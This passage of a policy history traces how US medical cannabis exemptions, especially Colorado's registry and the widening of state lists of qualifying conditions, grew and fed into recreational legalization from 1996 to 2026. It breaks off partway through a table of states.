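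Colorado's *Amendment 20* (2000) names cancer, glaucoma, and HIV or AIDS. It also covers any chronic or debilitating condition that causes wasting, severe pain, severe nausea, seizures or persistent muscle spasms, if the patient's doctor thinks cannabis may reasonably relieve it. California doctors could recommend cannabis for any illness it relieved, but in Colorado only the state health agency could add a condition. The list did not change as the program grew, and in January 2013 the registry was still reporting the original eight categories.

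Patients sent a doctor's signed statement to the agency and received a card valid for one year. They could have two ounces of cannabis and six plants, or more if they could show a medical need. A caregiver had to have "significant responsibility for managing the well-being" of the patient. The amendment did not mention shops.

It also left the agency little room to refuse applicants. Officials could deny a card if information was missing or false, or if the doctor had no Colorado license or named no listed condition, but they could not overrule a diagnosis. If they failed to answer within 35 days, the application counted as approved. The agency had denied 39 of 43,769 applications by the end of 2009, according to the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Medical Marijuana Registry Program Update* (2009).

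Doctors in Colorado, too, mostly had to take a patient's word about pain. The pain entry on Colorado's list of qualifying conditions therefore let in almost as many people as "any other illness" did in California, provided that a doctor would sign.

### The registry, 2001–2012

The registry opened in June 2001 and stayed tiny for years. The state did not always publish its figures in the same form, so the table gives the number of valid cards where that count exists and otherwise the running total of new applications. That total is higher than the number of patients because it includes people whose cards had lapsed or had not yet arrived.

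| Date | Patients with valid cards | New applications since June 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 512 | – |
| 2005 | 730 | – |
| 2006 | 1,040 | – |
| End of 2008 | 4,720 | – |
| February 2009 | 5,428 | 6,796 |
| September 2009 | – | 19,691 |
| End of 2009 | – | 43,769 |
| June 2010 | – | 99,559 |
| End of 2010 | – | 125,772 |
| June 2011 | 128,698 | – |
| November 2011 | 80,558 | – |
| End of 2012 | 108,526 | – |

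Ned Calonge, Colorado's chief medical officer, blamed a "perfect storm" of three events in 2009, according to *Growing Pains* (2010), a news story reposted by the Media Awareness Project. In March, Attorney General Eric Holder said federal raids on dispensaries would stop. The Colorado Board of Health then declined to limit how many patients one caregiver could have. In October, the Justice Department put its new policy in writing.

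The board's decision mattered because shops operated as caregivers. In 2004 the health department had limited each caregiver to five patients, but a Denver judge threw out the limit in 2007 because officials had adopted it without a public hearing. Once the board declined to set a new one, a storefront could sign up thousands of customers as patients, the way California buyers' clubs had.

State health officials later named the October memo as one reason for the rush. The monthly figures suggest that it sped up a rush already under way. The registry received about 900 new applications a month from the end of January to the end of June 2009, and about 3,000 a month from July to September. The department's September total was triple January's. The memo came out on October 19, and applications reached nearly 10,000 a month in November and December.

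Colorado's registry stopped growing in 2011, when it lost more than a third of its patients in five months. Westword (2012) reported that many people whose cards had expired were not renewing them. The trade newsletter MJBizDaily, in *More Cannabis Patients Join Colorado Medical Marijuana Registry, But Total Still Low* (2012), described dispensaries competing for a rapidly shrinking market. Patient numbers had partly recovered by the 2012 election, but dispensaries had learned that they could lose customers quickly.

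### Severe pain and the doctors who certified it

Severe pain was a qualifying condition for 87 percent of registered patients in January 2009 and 94 percent four years later, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medical Marijuana Regulatory System, Part II* (2013). Patients could list several conditions, and the auditor estimated that at least 30 percent in 2009 and at least 59 percent in 2013 had listed only severe pain. These minimums are too low, because everyone on the registry had to have a qualifying condition. Given that requirement, the auditor's table implies that at least 43 percent in 2009 and at least 65 percent in 2013 qualified through pain alone.

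Registered pain patients increased about 23-fold, from 4,388 to 101,751, but registered cancer patients also increased 15-fold, from 190 to 2,886, though cancer had not become 15 times as common. Many people with serious illnesses had evidently stayed off the registry while cannabis was hard to buy and federal raids continued. Pain was also the main condition among patients whose own family doctors had recommended cannabis, accounting for 76 percent of their cases in a survey cited by the auditor. Neither the growth in pain patients nor their high share is by itself a sign that healthy people were faking pain.

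The concentration of recommendations among a few doctors is harder to explain innocently. By October 2012, 903 doctors had recommended cannabis to the roughly 108,000 people with valid cards, and twelve of those doctors accounted for half the patients. The busiest had signed for 8,427 people in a year, or about 34 every working day. A typical American doctor has about 2,300 patients in all, and Colorado law required a full assessment of each applicant's history and condition, including a physical examination.

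The auditor also looked at 12 websites where Colorado doctors advertised their evaluations. On five, doctors said patients needed no medical records, and on two, they offered to approve extra plants for an additional fee. One doctor had recommended 501 plants for a single patient.

The constitution kept individual files confidential, so the auditor could see only totals and could not establish that any particular patient was ineligible. The same confidentiality made abuse hard to detect. In January 2011 the health department referred the five doctors who had signed the most recommendations to the state medical board. Together they had signed more than 22 percent of all recommendations over seven months. The board suspended one doctor's license and barred another from recommending cannabis. The department never made a second round of referrals based on its data. Nina Frant, one of the auditors,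 told The Durango Herald, "The system relies on doctors making only appropriate recommendations."

### The Ogden memo

In the *Memorandum for Selected United States Attorneys* (2009), Deputy Attorney General David Ogden advised federal prosecutors in states with medical cannabis laws that they should generally not focus their limited resources on people in "clear and unambiguous compliance" with those laws. His examples were seriously ill patients using cannabis on a doctor's recommendation and the caregivers supplying them.

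The rest of the memo was much stricter. Ogden wrote that prosecuting businesses that "unlawfully market and sell marijuana for profit" remained a priority, and that large amounts of cash could suggest trafficking. Compliance with state law was no defense in federal court, and prosecutors could still charge someone who had complied fully if other federal interests required it.

Most people heard only the first part. On the day of the memo, Zand (2009), in *Straight Dope*, told readers of the legal website FindLaw that the federal government would not prosecute medical use or sale. The Austin Chronicle's *Reefer Madness* (2009) announced, "The feds are backing off." Three days after the memo, the DEA (2009) stressed in a statement that the guidelines "do not legalize marijuana."

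Investors had some reason to share the optimistic reading. Opening a dispensary meant paying for a lease, equipment and stock that federal agents could seize, so even a modest fall in the risk of a raid made the investment more attractive. The word "unlawfully" also supported that reading, because every cannabis sale was unlawful under federal law and the word seemed redundant unless Ogden meant sales that broke state law too. An investor could conclude that a for-profit shop was safe if it obeyed state law.

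But it was doubtful that Colorado's shops obeyed state law. Amendment 20 had not provided for them, and in 2009 the Colorado Court of Appeals ruled that a caregiver must do more for a patient than supply cannabis. A dispensary that only sold cannabis could hardly be in "clear and unambiguous" compliance, so its owners had good reason to want state regulation.

### House Bill 10-1284

Police and prosecutors wanted the legislature to restore the five-patient limit, which would have put most dispensaries out of business. In June 2010, Governor Bill Ritter, a former district attorney, signed House Bill 10-1284, which restored the limit for caregivers, with exceptions, but also created a separate license for dispensaries. Dispensaries no longer had to pass as caregivers, so the limit now protected them from smaller competitors. By the end of 2012, only about 8,500 of the state's 108,000 patients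 had a registered caregiver.

A dispensary needed one license from its city or county and another from a new division of the state Department of Revenue, which checked the owners' criminal records and finances. It had to grow at least 70 percent of its cannabis itself or get that share from an affiliated grower. Lawmakers hoped this would stop cannabis from moving between the legal and illegal markets. Existing businesses could stay open while the state considered their applications, but nobody could open a new one for two years. Cities and counties could ban the businesses. License fees paid for the regulators, and the state collected sales tax on what the shops sold.

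Colorado had no reliable count of dispensaries before it licensed them. By October 2012 it had about 530 dispensaries, 740 growing sites, and 170 makers of edibles and other products, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medical Marijuana Regulatory System, Part I* (2013).

Enforcement was far weaker than the rules. The division took an average of 23 months to decide on the first applications, and 41 percent were still pending in October 2012. It spent $1.1 million on a system to track every plant from seed to sale but could not pay the last $400,000 to finish it. It laid off most of its staff for lack of money, and by February 2013 it had 15 employees to oversee about 1,440 businesses. MJBizDaily wrote in *Audit Could Lead to Increased Oversight of Medical Cannabis Industry in Colorado* (2013) that legislators elsewhere often praised Colorado's system as a model, while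 people in the local industry knew how poorly the state enforced it.

### Amendment 64

Colorado voters had rejected a measure to let adults possess an ounce of cannabis in 2006, when the state had about a thousand registered patients and few visible shops. The measure won 41 percent of the vote. Mason Tvert, who ran that campaign, tried again in 2012 with Brian Vicente, a lawyer who had represented patients and helped overturn the five-patient limit. Vicente is a clear example of someone who worked both to widen the medical exemption and to end the prohibition.

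They called their organization the Campaign to Regulate Marijuana Like Alcohol. Tvert had long argued that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and that it therefore made no sense to punish adults for choosing it. The campaign added that arrests wasted police time and that a legal market would take business away from criminals. The measure, *Personal use and regulation of marijuana* in the State of Colorado's constitution, let adults 21 or over possess an ounce and grow six plants, and let local governments ban the shops. It assigned the first $40 million a year from a new wholesale tax to building public schools.

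The campaign could use the medical market to answer the objection that nobody knew what legal sales would look like. Dispensaries had operated openly in Colorado since at least 2009, and the state had regulated them since 2010, although many were still waiting for a final decision on their licenses. The campaign could point to shops with security cameras, background checks and tax receipts, and propose the same for all adults. It also cited a federal survey in which the share of Colorado high school students who had recently used cannabis fell from 24.8 to 22 percent between 2009 and 2011, while the national figure rose. The drop was small enough to be chance, but it did not fit opponents' prediction that dispensaries would lead more teenagers to use the drug.

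Voters considered this argument before the state auditor published its two audits in March and June 2013. The audits would have weakened the claim that the state was tracking cannabis closely. They would have had less effect on the simpler claim that shops could sell cannabis openly without obvious disorder, which people could judge for themselves.

Most of the money for Colorado's Amendment 64 came from national legalization groups, not from the dispensaries. The Marijuana Policy Project, based in Washington, D.C., was the largest donor to the campaign, which raised more than $2 million, several times what its opponents had. Governor John Hickenlooper and the state attorney general opposed the measure. It passed with 55 percent of the vote and, like Proposition 215 in California, won more votes in the state than the Democratic president on the same ballot.

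The drafters had taken care not to threaten the medical businesses. The amendment left the medical system in place and required regulators who had to choose among applicants to favor those with experience in that system. In 2013 the legislature gave existing medical businesses a further advantage by letting them apply for recreational licenses from October of that year, while everyone else had to wait until the following July. Colorado's first recreational stores were therefore mostly medical dispensaries that had begun selling to recreational customers as well. The Medical Marijuana Enforcement Division dropped "Medical" from its name and took charge of both markets.

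### Washington

Washington's medical exemption had developed without this supervision. Initiative 692 passed in 1998 with 59 percent of the vote. Its list of conditions was somewhat stricter than Colorado's, covering pain only if standard treatment had failed to relieve it, but it did not set up a registry or provide for shops. Patients could possess a "sixty-day supply," which the state did not define until 2008. They had only a defense to raise in court, and in 2010 the state supreme court confirmed that a doctor's authorization did not stop police from searching a patient's home.

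In 2011 the Washington legislature passed a bill to license growers and dispensaries and create a registry. The state's two U.S. attorneys warned that state employees who carried it out could face federal charges, and Governor Christine Gregoire vetoed most of it. The U.S. Department of Justice later described such warnings as entirely consistent with the Ogden memo. One surviving section let up to ten patients share a "collective garden." Shops relied on it by making each customer a member of the garden for the few minutes a sale took. Seattle soon had a large retail trade that no state agency had licensed.

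The organizers of Initiative 502 could hardly cite this market as proof that regulation worked, so they promised to replace its disorder with control. Alison Holcomb of the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington led the campaign, and its sponsors included a former federal prosecutor and Seattle's city attorney. One advertisement featured a mother who said she did not like marijuana but thought it was time to discuss legalizing and taxing it. To reassure people like her, the drafters taxed each of three stages of production and sale at 25 percent, banned home growing for recreational users and set a strict limit on THC in drivers' blood.

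The Washington campaign raised about $6 million, including around $2 million from Peter Lewis, who had helped pay for Proposition 215. The measure passed with almost 56 percent of the vote, slightly more than Colorado's. A well-regulated medical market may have helped in Colorado, but the Washington campaign won without one.

The organized opposition to Initiative 502 had very little money, and many of the opponents came from the medical market. Steve Sarich, who ran a medical cannabis business, was one of its most visible leaders. He and others objected that patients who used cannabis daily could exceed the initiative's THC blood limit for drivers while sober, and would lose their licenses. They also expected the state to close the medical shops to protect the new taxed stores.

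They were right about the shops. Washington gave existing medical businesses no head start in its first round of recreational licensing and chose many of the store owners by lottery. In 2015 the legislature merged medical sales into the recreational system, and the collective gardens had to close the next year. Colorado's dispensaries had been promised a place in the new market, but their main trade group took no formal position on Amendment 64, so even there the industry did not lead the campaign.

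### Proposition 19 and the medical growers

California had seen a similar split two years earlier. Proposition 19 would have let adults possess an ounce of cannabis and grow a small plot, and let each city or county decide whether to allow sales. Its sponsor, Richard Lee, had made his money from the medical exemption. He ran Oaksterdam University, a trade school for the industry, and a medical dispensary in Oakland, and he put about $1.5 million from his businesses into the campaign.

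Many growers in Humboldt, Mendocino and Trinity counties, the center of California's cannabis farming, opposed him. Growers who supplied the medical market gained from each new patient, but they also gained from the prohibition that still applied to everyone else, because fear of arrest kept large farms out and prices high. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that legalization could cut pretax prices by more than 80 percent. Small growers in the hills doubted they could survive that, especially if Oakland went ahead with its plan to license a few industrial-scale farms.

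Some opponents of Proposition 19 had reasons other than money. Dennis Peron opposed it because he thought all adult use was already medical. Some patients feared that local governments would use their new powers under the measure to restrict medical growing, although its supporters denied that it would allow this.

People who profit from an exemption therefore have good reason to want it to cover more customers, but not necessarily to want the prohibition repealed. Lee could expect a larger retail market, while the growers expected to sell the same crop for much less. Proposition 19 lost with 46.5 percent of the vote, and all three growing counties rejected it. County totals are not a record of how the growers voted, and the measure would have failed even without those counties' votes, since most of the votes against it came from the rest of the state.

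## How qualifying conditions widened across the states, 1998–2026

California's open-ended clause and Colorado's registry came to cover far more people than their campaigns had discussed. Legislators who took up medical cannabis later, especially in the Northeast and Midwest, hoped to help seriously ill patients without the same expansion. Many wrote short lists of diseases, banned home growing and licensed only a few suppliers. Most of those lists then grew, usually by a condition or two at a time.

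### Who can add a condition

Only the legislature can add to a closed list of qualifying conditions. Vermont adopted such a list in 2004, covering cancer, HIV or AIDS, and multiple sclerosis. Legislators extended it in 2007 to other debilitating conditions that cause wasting, severe pain, severe nausea or seizures. In 2016 they added glaucoma and changed "severe pain" to "chronic pain," and in 2017 they added Crohn's disease, Parkinson's disease and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Vermont had 219 registered patients in 2009 and 5,313 in 2017, according to state figures collected in *Qualifying Conditions Of Medical Cannabis License Holders In The United States* (Boehnke, Gangopadhyay et al., 2019). The longer list explains only part of this increase, because the state's first dispensaries also opened in 2013.

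Other states let anyone petition a health agency to add a condition. In New Mexico, a board of medical practitioners reviews each petition and advises the health secretary, who decides. The state's 2007 statute named a few serious illnesses and left out chronic pain. By early 2009 the health department had added severe chronic pain and several other conditions, including PTSD, which no other state had yet named. In 2017 the secretary rejected opioid use disorder against the board's advice, and in 2019 a new secretary, under a new governor, accepted it.

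A list can also name a symptom, most often pain, which lets doctors widen the exemption, as they did in Colorado. Montana voters approved a list of this kind in 2004. After federal policy relaxed in 2009, traveling clinics approved hundreds of people in a day, and by 2011 the registry had passed 30,000 patients, about 3 percent of the state's population. The legislature voted that spring to repeal the exemption. Governor Brian Schweitzer vetoed the repeal but let a stricter law take effect. The new law required patients with chronic pain to have either objective proof of its cause, such as an X-ray or MRI scan, or a second doctor's confirmation.

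By 2012 Montana had 8,681 patients. The pain rule was not the only cause of the drop, since federal agents had raided growers across the state in March 2011 and many suppliers had closed. In November 2016 voters removed most of the restrictions and added PTSD, and within a year the number of patients rose from 7,785 to 21,881.

Finally, some states have no list of qualifying conditions. Maine had one from 1999 until 2018, when legislators replaced it with a rule that lets patients qualify if a medical provider thinks cannabis is likely to help. *Regulatory status of pesticide residues in cannabis*, a review that surveyed state programs around the end of 2020, found three jurisdictions with no listed conditions and ten more where doctors had full discretion to go beyond the list. Doctors could therefore approve a patient for any illness in 13 of the 34 programs it compared. Eleven others accepted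 petitions.

### New York, Minnesota and New Jersey

The growth of qualifying lists is clearest in the strictest programs, because lawmakers had set out to prevent it there. New Jersey passed its exemption in 2010, and Minnesota and New York passed theirs in 2014. None of the three allowed home growing, and Minnesota and New York also banned smoking. Pain generally qualified a patient only if it came from a listed disease. In 2017 New Jersey had 16,937 patients, while Michigan, which had only about a tenth more people but included severe and chronic pain on its list, had 269,553.

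| Decision | State | Condition added | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Minnesota | Intractable pain | Health commissioner |
| September 2016 | New Jersey | PTSD | Legislature |
| December 2016 | Minnesota | PTSD | Health commissioner |
| December 2016 | New York | Chronic pain | Health department |
| November 2017 | New York | PTSD | Legislature |
| November 2017 | Minnesota | Autism, sleep apnea | Health commissioner |
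| March 2018 | New Jersey | Anxiety, migraine, Tourette syndrome, two kinds of chronic pain | Health commissioner |
| July 2018 | New York | Any condition for which a doctor could prescribe an opioid | Health department |
| December 2018 | Minnesota | Alzheimer's disease | Health commissioner |
| January 2019 | New Jersey | Opioid use disorder | Health commissioner |
| July 2019 | New Jersey | Chronic pain of any kind, menstrual pain | Legislature |
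| December 2019 | Minnesota | Chronic pain, macular degeneration | Health commissioner |
| Late 2020 | Minnesota | Sickle cell disease, chronic tic disorders | Health commissioner |
| March 2021 | New York | Any condition a practitioner certifies | Legislature |
| November 2022 | Minnesota | Irritable bowel syndrome, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Health commissioner |
| 2024 | Minnesota | Any condition a practitioner certifies | Legislature |

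Parents of children with severe epilepsy did much to get Minnesota's law passed. Governor Mark Dayton had said he would not sign a bill that the police opposed, and the ban on smoking was one of the concessions that won their acceptance. In New Jersey, epilepsy was on the original list, but the rules made it hard for children to get cannabis in a form they could take. In August 2013 Brian Wilson, whose two-year-old daughter Vivian had a rare form of epilepsy, confronted Governor Chris Christie in a diner in front of television cameras and begged him not to let her die. Christie agreed within weeks to let minors have edible products. The family still moved to Colorado the next year.

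Veterans led the campaigns to make PTSD a qualifying condition. In 2016, New York's health commissioner reviewed PTSD and four other conditions, as the 2014 statute required, and declined to add any of them for lack of evidence. The legislature overrode him on PTSD the following year, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the bill on Veterans Day. Christie had said in 2013 that he was done expanding New Jersey's program, but in 2016 he signed a bill adding PTSD, only for patients who had not responded to conventional treatment.

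Of all the conditions added, pain had the largest effect on patient numbers. Minnesota's advisory panel of doctors, pharmacists and others recommended against adding it in 2015. Commissioner Edward Ehlinger admitted that strong evidence was scarce but added intractable pain, meaning pain that no other reasonable treatment had relieved. Four years later his successor added chronic pain, a broader category that included people who had not yet tried every other treatment. The legislature could have passed a law to block any of these additions before it took effect, but it never did.

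Officials increasingly cited the opioid epidemic to justify such changes. In 2018, New York and Illinois both let patients replace prescription opioids with cannabis. Officials who made this argument had to show only that cannabis was safer than the pills a patient might otherwise take, not that it treated any particular disease. Doctors can prescribe opioids for many kinds of pain, so the change tied eligibility to a very common kind of prescription.

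Minnesota's only two licensed suppliers wanted more patients too, since both lost millions of dollars in their first years because so few people enrolled. Low enrollment also meant high prices, and patients complained. The strict rules thus gave both sellers and patients a reason to ask for a longer list of qualifying conditions. In New Jersey, the largest change came from a new governor, Phil Murphy, who succeeded Christie in January 2018. Murphy favored recreational legalization and ordered a review of the medical program in his first days in office. Two months later his health commissioner, Shereef Elnahal, granted petitions that had been waiting since the Christie administration. By early 2021 the state had roughly 100,000 patients.

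### Why lists grow and seldom shrink

An official who refuses to add a condition has to refuse particular people, often to their faces at a public hearing. If the official agrees, any harm is spread across the whole state and over many years. A few more people get cards they do not need, and a little more cannabis is resold to people without cards, but nobody can identify a person who suffered because the state added Crohn's disease. The police and medical groups that oppose an addition mostly argue that good trials are lacking, which is a weak answer to a father appealing to an official in person.

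The procedures also favor widening. Advocates who lose can petition again the next year, while a condition that is added normally stays on the list. New York's refusal of PTSD lasted less than two years. Minnesota turned down anxiety more than once but kept receiving requests for it. In 2012 William Ulwelling, an Albuquerque psychiatrist, petitioned New Mexico to remove PTSD, by then one of the most common conditions on the state's registry. Veterans showed up to defend the listing, and the state kept it.

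News coverage shifted toward the newer groups of patients. In a 2018 article for The Monkey Cage, a *Washington Post* politics blog, the political scientists Daniel Mallinson and Lee Hannah reported Hannah's count of the paper's articles on medical cannabis. From 1995 to 1999, 73 articles mentioned HIV or AIDS, 56 mentioned cancer, and only 7 mentioned epilepsy, PTSD or opioid addiction. In the five years to 2017, 31 mentioned HIV or AIDS, while epilepsy, PTSD and opioid addiction together accounted for 195. Mallinson and Hannah argue that these newer patients seemed more relatable to the public and that conservative voters in particular might support cannabis as an answer to opioids. The counts fit that argument, but they don't measure what changed anyone's vote.

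Some additions corrected an omission rather than loosening the list. Sickle cell disease causes repeated attacks of severe pain, yet *Marijuana Use in Adults Living with Sickle Cell Disease* found it named in only three of the 29 state laws then in force, those of Connecticut, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Patients in other states might still qualify if their state's list included pain. Lists without a pain entry excluded them, though their need was at least as great as that of many patients who qualified.

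### Oklahoma's measure without a list

In June 2018, voters in conservative Oklahoma approved State Question 788 in a primary election with about 57 percent of the vote, against the advice of statewide Republican leaders. The measure listed no qualifying conditions and required doctors only to follow the standards they would apply to any other medication. A patient license cost $100 and lasted two years. The measure set no limit on the number of businesses, and a license to grow or sell cannabis cost $2,500, far less than applicants spent in states that awarded a few licenses by competition.

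The opposing campaign, which included medical and law enforcement groups, argued that the measure was recreational legalization under another name. Within weeks of the vote, the state board of health tried to narrow it by banning the sale of smokable cannabis and requiring a pharmacist in every dispensary. The board withdrew both rules after the attorney general advised that it had exceeded its authority.

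More than 100,000 people had licenses within a year. At the peak, around the start of 2022, Oklahoma had more than 380,000 patients, nearly one resident in ten, along with over 9,000 licensed growers and more than 2,000 dispensaries. Few doctors took part. Boehnke, Sinclair and colleagues, in *Trends in U.S. Medical Cannabis Registrations, Authorizing Clinicians, and Reasons for Use*, found 0.8 authorizing clinicians per 1,000 patients in Oklahoma in 2022, compared with 7.7 nationally and 109 in Mississippi, where the program had just opened.

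The legislature tightened the program. In 2019 it passed rules on testing, packaging and inspection. In 2022, after police had linked many farms to illegal sales in other states, it stopped issuing new business licenses and raised fees for large growers. The state also began tracking plants from seed to sale that year. Lawmakers later extended the license freeze to August 2026. By 2025 fewer than 3,000 growers were left, and the number of patients had fallen below 350,000.

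These Oklahoma measures targeted farms and shops. Lawmakers never added a list of qualifying conditions for patients, although its absence had been opponents' main complaint in 2018. Revoking the licenses of growers who break the law is much easier than revoking those of several hundred thousand patients who can vote. Oklahoma voters nevertheless rejected recreational legalization in March 2023.

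### What patients register for

In 2016, chronic pain made up 64.5 percent of the conditions that patients reported to state registries. Boehnke and colleagues compared these reports with a 2017 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The review had found substantial or conclusive evidence that cannabis or its compounds help with chronic pain in adults, nausea from chemotherapy, and muscle spasms from multiple sclerosis. Those three accounted for 84.6 percent of the reported conditions.

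That figure is only partly reassuring. It counts every kind of chronic pain as well supported, and the researchers suspected that some people registered for pain because their real illness was not on the list. Many trials also tested measured doses of pharmaceutical products, not the cannabis that dispensaries sell.

The lists rested on much weaker evidence than the registrations did. *Narrative review of the safety and efficacy of marijuana* (Belendiuk, Baldini and Bonn-Miller, 2015) examined twelve conditions that at least 80 percent of medical cannabis states accepted, plus PTSD, and found too little evidence to recommend cannabis for most of them. One of these was glaucoma, Robert Randall's disease, which stayed on the lists even though cannabis lowers eye pressure for only three or four hours and not in every patient. Kevin Boehnke told AJMC, a managed-care journal, that policy was "far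 ahead of the science."

The share of reported conditions with strong evidence then fell from 70.4 percent in 2020 to 53.8 percent in 2022, according to Boehnke, Sinclair and colleagues. Reports of anxiety rose from 5,067 to 274,556, and by 2022 anxiety and PTSD made up more than a quarter of reported conditions. The National Academies had rated the evidence for both as limited. Part of the rise came from large states starting to accept anxiety as a qualifying condition, as Pennsylvania did when its health secretary added it in 2019. The pandemic may also have contributed, and some states changed how they reported. More registrations also fell under headings such as "all other conditions," which nobody can check against evidence.

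The conditions patients report depend heavily on which ones their state accepts. *Comparing medical cannabis use in 5 US states* (Mahabir, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied almost 54,000 people who had visited one company's clinics. In Colorado, 78.7 percent gave chronic pain as their main condition. In Connecticut, whose list had no general entry for chronic pain or anxiety, 70.4 percent gave PTSD. Differences in trauma rates between the two states are unlikely to explain this contrast.

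One explanation is that people with pain stayed away in Connecticut and people with PTSD came instead. Another is that many patients had several problems and reported whichever one qualified. The second explanation fits the study's finding that 35 percent of the Connecticut patients wanted cannabis for at least five other conditions. But all the Connecticut patients came from one clinic in Hartford, so they may not represent the state. Either way, registry data are a poor guide to why people use cannabis.

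The registries show how many people wanted legal protection. States reported about 4.1 million patients in 2022, up from 3.1 million in 2020, even without figures from California. Enrollment grew mostly where cannabis was still illegal for everyone else, and it fell in 13 of the 15 jurisdictions with recreational shops. In Arizona it dropped from 295,295 to 129,836 within two years of recreational legalization. Some of the patients who left had probably needed only the legal protection, while others may have kept treating an illness with cannabis from a recreational shop to avoid paying for a doctor's visit and a license.

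### Strict and loose programs compared

Williams, Olfson and colleagues (2016), in *Older, Less Regulated Medical Marijuana Programs Have Much Greater Enrollment Rates*, scored 24 programs on how closely they resembled ordinary medicine. A program got a point for each of seven features:

- a genuine doctor-patient relationship
- supply only through licensed producers and shops
- testing and labeling
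- no smoked products
- a limit of 30 days' supply
- a check of the patient's prescription history
- special training for doctors

The researchers called a program "medicalized" if it scored at least two. Fourteen programs scored lower, including eight that scored zero. Among the 19 programs already operating in October 2014, the nonmedicalized ones enrolled 1,030 people per 100,000 residents, while the medicalized ones enrolled 58. The nonmedicalized programs had 99.4 percent of all patients.

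Much of this difference may be due to how long the programs had existed. The loose programs had existed for 13 years on average and the strict ones for less than three. Only five strict programs had opened. The scoring also left out the list of conditions, so we cannot tell from the study how much a short list reduces enrollment. The features most strongly linked to low enrollment were licensed supply and mandatory testing.

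Fairman (2016), in *Trends in Medical Marijuana Participation Across 13 US States*, also found that supply mattered. Before 2009, fewer than 5 people per 1,000 were registered in the states he studied. Registration then jumped to between 15 and 30 per 1,000 adults in Colorado, Montana and Michigan, which did not prohibit dispensaries, and grew much less in states that did. It fell in all three after they restricted dispensaries or access for chronic pain. Listing pain as a qualifying condition therefore seems to produce high enrollment only when patients can buy cannabis conveniently.

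Loose programs may also have raised cannabis use. Williams, Santaella-Tenorio and colleagues compared survey answers before and after states passed their laws, using states without such laws as a control (*Loose regulation of medical marijuana programs*). In states with loose programs, past-month use among adults aged 26 and over rose by about 1.5 percentage points. They found no such rise in states with strict programs, but only four of those programs had started during the study, too few to rule one out. They found no increase in cannabis addiction or teenage use after either kind of program began.

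The first four states to legalize recreational use all had loose medical programs, so Williams and colleagues predicted in 2016 that states with strict, "medicalized" programs "may be much less likely" to follow in the foreseeable future. Eight of the nine medicalized states had legalized recreational use by 2023 (New Hampshire had not), and 13 of the 14 states with loose programs have legalized it (Hawaii has not). The loose states generally legalized first, but a strict program did not keep a state from legalizing. Several of the strict programs had also loosened considerably before their states legalized.

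### States that limited THC

Some states exempted only products with very little THC and a large share of cannabidiol (CBD), a compound that does not cause a high. Utah and about ten other states passed such laws in 2014, mostly for children with severe epilepsy, after a CNN documentary featured a Colorado girl who had far fewer seizures when she took CBD oil. In 2019, seventeen states still allowed only these products, according to *Legal and Regulatory Issues Governing Cannabis and Cannabis-Derived Products*.

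Texas's 2015 law covered only epilepsy that other drugs had failed to control, and it limited THC to 0.5 percent. Legislators added multiple sclerosis, autism, terminal cancer and other conditions in 2019. In 2021 the state House voted to add chronic pain and raise the limit to 5 percent, but the Senate accepted only PTSD, all cancers and a limit of 1 percent. Lawmakers added chronic pain in 2025, ten years after the original law, and increased the number of licensed suppliers from three to fifteen.

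The THC limit held better than the list of qualifying conditions, because a longer list does not change what patients can buy, and recreational users have little interest in a product that will not get them high. Supply was even tighter in Georgia, where a 2015 law let registered patients possess low-THC oil, but they could not lawfully buy any in the state until 2023. Texas and Georgia also have no ballot initiatives, so advocates had to persuade legislative leaders, who could decline to hold a vote. Iowa has none either, and when its legislature passed a bill to relax the THC limit in 2019, Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed it. In 2018 the FDA approved a CBD medicine for two severe forms of childhood epilepsy, so some of the children legislators had written these laws for could then get a prescription instead.

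None of these barriers was permanent. Voters in Florida, Missouri and Utah replaced low-THC laws with much broader exemptions, and legislators did the same in Alabama and Kentucky. Virginia moved fastest. Its legislature allowed CBD and a related oil for severe epilepsy in 2015, and three years later it voted unanimously to let doctors recommend cannabis oil for any diagnosed condition.

### The dispute over broad access

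*Six policy lessons relevant to cannabis legalization* (2019), by the drug policy researchers Chelsea Shover and Keith Humphreys, warned of the harms of "a medical system only in name." It recommended that states either regulate medical cannabis like other medicine or merge it with the recreational market. The eight programs that met none of the seven criteria in the 2016 study fit that description, and so does a state where one clinician approves 1,250 patients. By issuing a card, such a program presents cannabis to patients as a treatment for their illness, though in many cases nobody has tested whether it is.

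Defenders of broad access reply that a list is a poor substitute for a doctor's judgement. Doctors routinely prescribe approved drugs for uses that the regulator never reviewed, and a patient with sickle cell disease is just as ill if the legislature left the disease off its list. Mahabir and colleagues suggest that patients excluded by a strict list may turn to illegal sellers and see no doctor. Their data came from clinics that charge for evaluations and so have an interest in broad eligibility, but the concern is reasonable. A Canadian article, *Why a distinct medical stream is necessary to support patients using cannabis*, objects to merging the medical and recreational markets. It argues that people who use cannabis for an illness still need advice from a health professional, and that Canada's recreational law does nothing to ensure they get it.

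The comparison with other prescribing is weaker than it looks because a drug prescribed for an unapproved use has at least passed trials for another use and comes in known doses. Most cannabis products have not passed such trials, and Boehnke, Sinclair and colleagues note that many doctors have had little training in how to use them. The defenders' argument is strongest for doctors who know their patients and follow up on the treatment, and much weaker for a clinic that sees each applicant once a year to renew a card.

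## States that followed, states that stopped and votes on repeal, 2012–2026

Between November 2012 and November 2023, twenty-four states that already had a medical exemption legalized recreational use. Sixteen others have kept the exemption without legalizing recreational use, five of them after ballot measures to legalize it failed. No state has repealed recreational legalization. In November 2026 Massachusetts became the first to vote on repeal, and about three-quarters of its voters rejected it.

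### The twenty-four states

Most of the years in the table come from the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview* (2026). The federation dates Virginia's exemption from the state's 2015 epilepsy law, but the table leaves out such narrow low-THC laws and uses Virginia's broader 2018 law instead.

| State | Medical law | Recreational law | Years between | Decided by |
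|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2000 | 2012 | 12 | Voters |
| Washington | 1998 | 2012 | 14 | Voters |
| Alaska | 1998 | 2014 | 16 | Voters |
| Oregon | 1998 | 2014 | 16 | Voters |
| California | 1996 | 2016 | 20 | Voters |
| Maine | 1999 | 2016 | 17 | Voters |
| Massachusetts | 2012 | 2016 | 4 | Voters |
| Nevada | 2000 | 2016 | 16 | Voters |
| Michigan | 2008 | 2018 | 10 | Voters |
| Vermont | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | Legislators |
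| Illinois | 2013 | 2019 | 6 | Legislators |
| Arizona | 2010 | 2020 | 10 | Voters |
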